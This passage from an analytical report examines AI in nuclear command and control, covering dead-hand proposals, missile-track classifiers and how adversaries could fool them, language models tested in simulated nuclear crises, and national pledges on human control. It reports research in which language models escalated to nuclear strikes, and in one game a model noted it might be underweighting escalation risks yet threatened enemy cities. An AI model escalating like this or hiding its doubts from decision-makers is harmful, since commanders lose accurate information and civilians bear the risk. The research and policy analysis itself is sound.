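O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that the new weapons had changed much. A hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it leaves leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach a headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He thought Russia had designed the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

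His argument about gliders is convincing for attacks from Russian territory, but the older threat from submarines remains. In 1981, the Reagan administration's analysts found only 3.5 minutes to work with. The shortage of time is therefore real, but because it is decades old, it is poor evidence that the United States suddenly needs a machine to decide.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the data it would receive, because an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. A program that plays the board game Go, by contrast, always has the position of every piece. O'Brien admitted that people would struggle too, but saw no sign that a computer would do better.

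### Whether an automatic threat is more believable

A nuclear threat may fail because nobody believes a leader would carry it out and bring retaliation on his own country. A computer does not factor in retaliation unless somebody programs it to. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible in the same way.

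British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Respondents then read that he had explicitly threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. This threat had two versions, one in which Putin kept control of the decision and another in which an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

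The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Respondents | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Estimated risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
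| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (0.56 points) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two groups because a real system might let someone override the computer.

The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague threat, compared with 56% after an explicit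 one.

These results offer only indirect support for an American dead hand. Respondents were reacting to an aggressor who threatened to use nuclear weapons first, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack. Respondents also knew that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real enemy would have to believe a claim about secret software, and might suspect a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and warn that they could increase the risk of nuclear use. Their study appeared in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026), and they wrote about the subject again that August in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

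### Why missile defence is different

Automatic firing is easier to justify for interceptors. Launching one needlessly usually does little harm, as with needlessly ordering bomber crews to their aircraft, so even a small chance of a real attack is reason enough to fire. The 98% warning is therefore an excellent basis for launching an interceptor, although it was too weak a basis for launching an ICBM.

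In 1969, opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested that the United States could instead protect its ICBMs by launching them on warning. According to the National Security Archive, a White House analyst prepared a reply calling this "dangerous and irresponsible", because half of the first reports from one type of radar were false. Even the new warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year. A country could tolerate that rate if the result was a few wasted interceptors, but not if it was a nuclear launch.

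President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, made the problem of time much harder. Its most ambitious plans called for weapons in space that would hit missiles while their motors were still burning, which typically lasts three to five minutes. In Marsh's model, a computer needs 2.5 minutes to detect a launch and label it a threat. That leaves between half a minute and two and a half minutes to fire and hit the missile, too little time to hold a conference. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985, argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. He mainly worried that the defence would fail in a real attack. The United States never deployed those weapons, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a new defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors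 in space for the same purpose.

Interceptors fired by mistake can still kill people, as Patriot missiles did in 2003. A weapon that must fire within minutes of a launch may also have to fire before the rocket's course is clear, and this would have been a danger with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. An interceptor fired at a peaceful rocket could kill astronauts, and a salvo of interceptors might be mistaken for an attack.

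A false alarm could also use up the interceptors. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California in 2025. If it fired four at each target, 11 nonexistent warheads would exhaust them. The false alarm in November 1979 showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles alone. People can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand when to allow automatic firing and how many interceptors to hold back.

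### Making it safe to wait

Launching ICBMs early saves them from being destroyed by incoming warheads and may hit enemy missiles that have not yet launched, but it does not stop warheads already in flight. If enough weapons and someone able to order their use would survive anyway, the president gains little by firing before he is sure the attack is real.

Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on survivable forces means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But most of those people would die whether the president retaliated before or after the warheads landed, unless the expectation of a quick response had deterred the attack. Their objection about cost is stronger, because missiles that move by road or rail would require a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

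The case for hurrying may also be weaker than it was when the United States adopted launch under attack. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. They propose a delayed strike that the president can cancel. He could ready the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side, and use the extra time to check where the attack had come from or choose a smaller response. Missiles could still be destroyed in their silos during the delay, so the plan depends on enough silos or submarines surviving.

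Submarines at sea offer the best chance of that. Suppose a country has eight on patrol and an enemy has a 70% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, at least one survives 94% of the time. But a new way of detecting submarines might expose all eight at once. Schwartz and Horowitz note that researchers have considered whether AI could help an attacker track them.

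The harder problem is keeping alive someone with authority to give the order. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort. British submarines already carry such letters, in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Perimeter, the commander has to interpret a loss of contact with home, but his submarine is hidden and he can take much longer to decide. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one sign the commander would check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

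## What current AI systems do with uncertain military information

The AI system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would detect an attack, interpret it and choose a response. Existing military projects usually cover one of these tasks at a time. Developers say machine learning already helps classify signals in American missile warning. Armed forces use AI to combine intelligence in conventional wars, and the Pentagon wants to extend this to missile threats. Most software that recommends action is still in trials. There appears to be no public evidence that any country uses a language model in its nuclear command.

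### Sorting missile tracks

US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That works out to five or six real events a month. A false alarm here is a track that turns out not to be a missile, so nearly all are far less serious than the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

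To reduce the number of events operators must examine, a Space Force team proposed software that draws on operators' past logs. It analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, operators would examine about 1,300 events a month instead of 6,500.

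The claim about real events is weaker than it sounds. If the study had the same mix of tracks as daily operations, only about 83 of them were real. A filter that wrongly discards 3.5% of real tracks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of keeping all 83. The study may have included more real tracks, but Sodders does not give the number. In daily use, such a filter would lose one real event about every five months, among more than 25,000 correctly discarded tracks. Staff would have little chance of finding it by rechecking a random sample. Checking whether the filter kept launches they know about from other sources would work better.

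Such an error matters more if the software hides rejected tracks from operators, because they then can't correct it. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, described a more cautious arrangement to the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024. He said the system would mark a track as unlikely to be a missile but still show it to an operator, who would decide.

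The Space Force expected to accept the software by early 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. The evidence is better for FORGE, a new ground system that processes data from the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, which ran the Space Force's operational units, announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data processing into operations on 23 September 2025. SpaceWar quoted an executive at its developer, SciTec, as saying that it had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and could detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". This vendor's description does not specify what the machine learning decides. Stengel also noted that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so better detection may increase the need for filtering.

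### No data on a nuclear attack

Northrop trained its software on real-world data. That works well for single launches, because countries test missiles regularly and have fired many in recent wars. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so a model can learn about one only from tests, smaller attacks and simulations. Stengel said that when a country changes its weapons or introduces new ones, engineers have to add them to the training.

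A model can be very confident about an object unlike anything in its training data. A simple classifier combines the features of a track into a score, *z*, and converts the score into a probability that the track is a missile:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose every track in the training data scored between −4 and 4. A familiar missile at the top of that range gets a probability of 98.2%. A new object that moves much faster than any training example might score 10, which gives 99.995%. The formula measures how far the object lies on one side of a dividing line, but not whether the training data included anything like it, so the strangest object can get the most confident label. A new weapon on an unusual path might score −10, and the classifier would dismiss it just as confidently. Large neural networks are more complicated, but they usually turn scores into probabilities in a similar way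 and can make the same mistake.

Simulations partly make up for the lack of data on real nuclear attacks, but they include only attacks that their designers thought of. A model trained on them also learns to recognise simulated attacks, so it would probably have mistaken the training data that appeared on NORAD's warning screens in November 1979 for a real attack.

Engineers can have the software abstain when a track is too unlike the training data, but a real nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar. Abstaining would then help only if a person or another sensor could determine in time whether the track was an attack.

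### Deliberate deception

An enemy can make errors more likely by choosing which missiles and decoys to launch, and when. Suppose a filter keeps 99% of real missile tracks in tests, and the 1% it discards all come from one unusual type of missile. An attacker who learns this can fire only that type, and the filter will discard every track. In Turner's model, sensors missed each missile independently, so a 20-missile attack would nearly always produce enough detections for a warning, but here a single weakness hides all 20. The average error rate in tests is therefore a poor guide to how the filter would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

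Decoys can also produce false missile detections. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, asked industry for sensors that can distinguish decoys from real missiles. It planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The request suggests that the Pentagon wants better protection than its present sensors provide.

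An enemy could also target the classifier. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An enemy without access to the satellite's data link could not edit its images and would have to change the heat or shape of a real object, which is much harder. How well this would work against missile-warning software is not publicly known. Dual phenomenology is still a good defence, because the same deception would have to fool both an infrared sensor and a radar. It offers less protection if a single vulnerable program merges the two signals.

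### Combining intelligence into an assessment

Maven, which US forces used in Iran, is the best-known example of AI that combines military intelligence. It began as a pilot project with technology companies to interpret drone and satellite footage. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research institute, warns that many claims about how well such technology works remain untested.

The clearest public plan for missile threats is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The planned software would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, attribute events to particular adversaries, and update its models of enemy weapons in real time. It would have to display new data within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. Its alerts would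 carry confidence scores and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly into "automated workflows".

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with wartime missile defence, where operators have to ration interceptors. The article calls the planned system open-source, but the request mentions only open standards. The request does not mention nuclear command, and it is not publicly known whether the software would supply data to the nuclear warning chain.

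Contractors must show the system's reasoning and the origin of its data, and give the government documentation of the models and training data. These requirements would help a person check the system. But the request also requires "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects "in degraded data environments", where high confidence is hardest to justify. This may mean only that the software should send a notification when its confidence is high and otherwise send none. A contractor could also read it as a requirement for confident answers from poor data, and the request does not require the software to report that the data are insufficient. The ability to use synthetic data and experience in validating a model against realistic test cases are listed only as advantages that might distinguish one bidder from another.

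A confidence score can also mislead an officer who does not know what went into it. In the earlier example, a confirmed warning during a crisis was 31% likely to be true if the two sensors shared a fault. That figure already included the higher risk of attack in a crisis. If software that reads intelligence reports displays 31%, and the officer then allows for the crisis again, he will arrive at about 98%. To avoid this, the display would have to show the prior probability separately from the sensor evidence.

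### Spotting faulty sensors and saving time

AI could also prevent some false alarms. Agahi's proposal to check sensor readings for signs of faulty equipment is promising because working sensors produce enormous amounts of normal data every day. A program can learn from this data what normal readings look like, without any examples of an attack.

An internal Space Force review from January 2026 found a "high probability" that engineers would discover critical defects in a new network of missile-alert satellites only after launch, according to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The network had 42 of its planned 154 satellites in orbit. The agency in charge said it had paused launches in 2025, partly to deal with such concerns.

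A real attack would also look abnormal, so a program that treats every unusual satellite reading as a fault might dismiss it. Engineers can reduce this risk by monitoring things an attack on the ground would not change, such as a satellite's temperature and power supply. This monitoring would still miss faults outside the sensors, like the failed chip of June 1980.

AI may save less time than its advocates hope, because faster software cannot shorten the wait for a missile to come into a radar's view. But AI could help people dismiss a false alarm sooner. A program that showed every command post the same sensor data might have considerably shortened the 15 minutes NORAD needed to dismiss the false alarm of 3 June 1980.

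Time saved by AI helps only if people can use it to check the information. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Bartley Stewart, a Space Force data and AI officer, as saying that AI improves decisions if it speeds up responses, reduces mental effort or increases confidence in the data. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the data are reliable. A faster response may make the decision worse if it takes away time that people could have used to get a second reading.

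### Recommending action

Siegel's *In the Seat* describes a two-week US military experiment in Nevada in which six company teams and one military team built AI tools that recommend actions against a target and match those actions with suitable weapons or other capabilities. Air Force Colonel John Ohlund wanted computers to consider every possible effect so that staff could give the commander a "menu of decisions" faster.

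Planners have used AI for slower work as well. In November 2025, teams at a US Space Command summit tried three AI tools while preparing the command's campaign order for 2026, according to *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026). They gave the tools doctrine and reference documents, and staff checked the results, a process one organiser called "AI generated, human curated". The summit lasted four days. A president with 14 minutes could not check a list of options this way, and would have trouble noticing that a sensible option was missing.

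Planned missile-defence systems would give software more decisions to make. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation, says interceptors and tracking systems must have AI to cope with fast, manoeuvrable missiles, and it plans to demonstrate a system of interceptors in space by 2028. The Army's Major General Frank Lozano expects missile-defence software to have trigger points at which it must pass a decision to a human, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Defense*. This resembles abstention, but the trigger points, as described, limit the kinds of decision the software may make. Software could stay within those limits and still act on bad data, so it would need a separate rule for abstaining when the evidence is poor.

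Software in US nuclear command already presents response options to commanders, according to Saltini and colleagues. It is not publicly known whether machine learning helps choose or rank them.

### Language models in simulated crises

Little is known about real systems, so researchers have tested commercial language models in simulated crises. Two studies from 2024 established this approach. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

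In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

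Payne reports that 95% of games included at least one tactical nuclear strike. Models never chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding or withdrawing. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the simulation randomly escalated it to imitate an accident or a misunderstood order. Payne set the chance of this at 5% to 15% whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, including a threat.

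The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the players read that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that the intelligence about an enemy attack was credible, so the models never had to judge whether a warning was true. Because the models played under these rules, the results do not show how often they would recommend nuclear use to a government.

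Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a contrast at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways. The result is still a good reason to test any such model under time pressure, because a model that is calm without a deadline may not stay calm with one.

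The other large test covers many more cases but has no opponent making moves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on AI for missile defence. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected 380,560 responses.

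In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of responses. The share of responses choosing either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. It averaged 31% when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Some of that difference may reasonably reflect national doctrine, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

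The models often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
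| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

For about a quarter of these prompts, a commander who asked only once might therefore have received either a nuclear or a non-nuclear recommendation by chance. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets the model's answers vary. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable but would hide the model's uncertainty without reducing it.

Software could use the disagreement by running a question several times and passing it to a person whenever the answers differ. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because a model that gives a nuclear answer 10% of the time will give five non-nuclear answers in a row 59% of the time. A consistent answer can also be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it chose nuclear use most often.

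Neither test gave the models much chance to say that they lacked information.

| Could the model... | Payne's games | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| wait? | Not for more data, though it could choose a mild action such as a diplomatic protest | It could choose no escalation, but there was no later turn |
| request information? | No such action | Not in the main test |
| decline to decide? | No such action | Not a listed option, but the researchers recorded refusals, which were rare |

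Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of the fixed options by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts and asking for an alternative. Models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on other subjects. Most of the alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The fixed options therefore sometimes forced a simpler answer than models would otherwise have given, but the sample is too small to show how often models would ask for more evidence if they could.

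These simulations can reveal weaknesses that a buyer should look for, such as unstable answers and sensitivity to deadlines. They cannot show how well a model would judge a real warning, because the models were given the facts in words and there were no correct answers to score against. They also left out the human adviser or commander, who might reject a model's recommendation or follow it too readily. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

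### What reaches the person who decides

A language model that only gives advice, or a filter that only tidies a display, can still shape the decision. Anita McCorvey, who led the Space Force's proposal for sorting missile tracks, told Sodders that she wanted to reduce what operators have to read and evaluate "so that all they have to do is make the final decision". That would help a tired operator with 6,500 events a month, but he would then depend on the software for nearly everything he knows about each event.

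Uncertainty can disappear when one program passes its result to the next. Suppose a classifier assigns a 90% probability that an object is a missile. If it is, a second program assigns a 90% probability that it is heading for North America, and if that is also right, a third assigns a 90% probability that the launch was hostile. The chance that all three are right is only about 73%. But if each program passes on only its most likely answer, the commander sees a hostile missile heading for North America, with a confidence of 90%. Even careful thought about that figure would not reveal that it is too high.

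A language model's recommendation can leave out a doubt that appears elsewhere in the same answer. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote in its assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn chose to threaten the enemy's cities with nuclear attack. A commander who received only the recommendation would not know about the doubt.

Operators need filters because they cannot examine every track, so showing them everything is not a solution. A display could instead show the combined probability of 73%, the step that added the most doubt, and the best explanation the software rejected. Designers would still have to decide, long before the crisis, which doubts are worth showing.

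## What governments have promised about human control

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, however much they use AI. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the information that a leader relies on. Promises about information matter more in a false alarm, because a leader can freely decide to retaliate against an attack that is not happening.

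Suppose that in a crisis, a program combines satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports and writes a one-page assessment that an attack is under way. Nobody checks the assessment against the sensor data before it reaches the president. The president reads it, talks to advisers for five minutes and orders a launch, and officers carry out the order. A human has made the decision, but the program supplied the only account of the facts.

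### How far each nuclear pledge reaches

The table shows how the main pledges apply to this example. Their wording comes from an Arms Control Association collection, which quotes the Russian pledge in an unofficial machine translation.

| Pledge | What people must control or do | Does it allow the unchecked assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No, if the assessment is "critical" |
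| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | No, if the assessment is "critical" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Yes |
| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Depends on "meaningful" |
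| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems", with humans taking "ultimate responsibility" | Yes, unless warning software is a "relevant" weapons system |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably |
| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions", with a human "in the loop" | No, if writing the assessment counts as "informing" |
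| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement must play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Probably |

The United States, Britain and France submitted their joint text to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and France referred to it again in its 2026 report under the treaty. The pledge's scope depends on the meaning of "critical". If the word covered the automatic alerts that American warning software already generates, the United States would arguably break the pledge whenever that software worked as designed, so the three governments must have meant a narrower set of actions. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that no country had fully explained which actions count as critical.

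The joint text also requires "human control and involvement". An officer who glances at the assessment for ten seconds and forwards it is involved, and he arguably has control because he could have held it back. He could therefore satisfy the wording without independently checking the assessment.

In May 2026, the Trump administration dropped the words "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The new wording could cover more actions, since it is no longer limited to critical ones, but it could also require less human control, because one person anywhere in the process might be enough.

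Section 1638 is the only American commitment in the table that is a statute. In the passage the Arms Control Association quotes, Congress stated that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action when officers carry out a president's decision. The passage does not cover how the president learns of an attack, so a later president could abandon the promise about "informing" without violating that passage.

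The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was narrower than what the United States had already promised alone, but it was valuable because it committed China to human control of the use of nuclear weapons, whereas China's 2025 white paper refers to weapons systems in general. A joint promise about "informing" would have been harder to write. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term NC3 mainly for the software in its technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management. The same sentence might therefore have covered different equipment in each country.

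Russia's wording would probably allow Perimeter as usually described, since a crew in a bunker makes the final decision to fire. The head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, quoted by Su and colleagues, has said it is "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the technology is not yet "fully studied and worked out". Better software could remove that objection, but it would not affect a promise based on responsibility, such as China's.

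India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions "will remain under human control". That October, its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The second statement is narrower and weaker, but this may reflect loose drafting rather than a change of policy. Pakistan has gone further than India on paper by endorsing the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the three Western powers' language on "informing and executing". In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

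The wider pledges matter because US Strategic Command already uses AI. In March 2026, its head said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret "vast data streams", as Kimball quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say which data he meant. If they include warning data, the command is using AI to inform nuclear decisions, and it keeps the American promise only if people really check the results, which outsiders cannot confirm.

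### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly tried to set a common standard on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand covers the systems as well as the decision to launch, so a program that writes threat assessments would need human oversight.

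The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. None of the nuclear-weapon states voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

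Britain and France voted against a resolution that took note of their own promise. They did not withdraw the promise, and they may have objected to other parts of the resolution, such as the statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees that nobody will use them. The United States objected more broadly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before.

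General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and later discussions have produced little more. When UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, many participants stressed that humans must make nuclear decisions. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measure. Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in September 2026, but there appears to be no public report of a new vote on it. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026).

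### Judgment or control over conventional weapons

The United States has promised less human control over conventional weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Su and colleagues describe as a lower bar than a human in the loop, and it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 400 square kilometres for six hours and attack anything its software identifies as a tank. He has chosen the task, the area and the time, but nobody approves each strike. His own military decides whether he exercised enough judgment when he launched it.

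A flexible standard makes some sense. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot approve each interception, while a crew hunting vehicles near a town can often approve each attack. A single rule strict enough for attacks near a town might disable the ship's defences. Britain also holds that human involvement should vary with the weapon and its setting. However, this flexibility leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for challenging a decision.

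Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. According to a 2024 UN report summarised by Su and colleagues, states also considered it necessary that operators know enough about the weapon and the surroundings to comply with the law, and that they can limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack, change the mission, and switch the weapon off.

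The commander would need to know how often the drone's software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and he would need a working link to call the drone back. If jamming cut that link, he could no longer stop the drone, even though he had set sensible limits beforehand. "Meaningful" control would therefore add conditions that "appropriate" judgment leaves to the commander and his superiors, but it would still allow some autonomous attacks.

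Russia objects that "meaningful human control" has no clear definition in international law, and it has said the same of other terms, including "predictability" and "explainability". The objection is partly right, since governments have never agreed how much control is meaningful. Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no more precise. But vague terms are common in the laws of war, which already require armed forces to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "disproportionate" harm to civilians. Lawyers and courts make such terms more precise by applying them to cases.

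The higher nuclear standard and the lower conventional one may soon apply to the same data. The Pentagon has been building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and to interpret sensor data with AI. One of the project's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the network, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). If a program identifies missile launchers for a conventional strike and the same result later appears in a nuclear threat assessment, it is unclear which standard the program's designers have to meet.

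### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and has supported new rules by wide margins, though its resolutions leave the drafting to others.

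| Vote | For, against, abstaining | What the text called for |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report on the views of governments and others |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | More work on the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the wording on future negotiation. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* gives the date for 2026 as 29 October.

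The number of supporters hardly changed as the request grew stronger, but the list of opponents did. In 2023 India voted no, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. In 2026 the United States voted no, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained, and has said it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

On 5 September 2026, the CCW's experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that the group had also agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

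That question went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reported that Washington wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted the work finished in one year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

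The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the countries settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the agreed word as "elaborate".

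Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The agreement gives the experts a task and a deadline. But the countries that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028, and under the consensus rule any one of them can still block a treaty.

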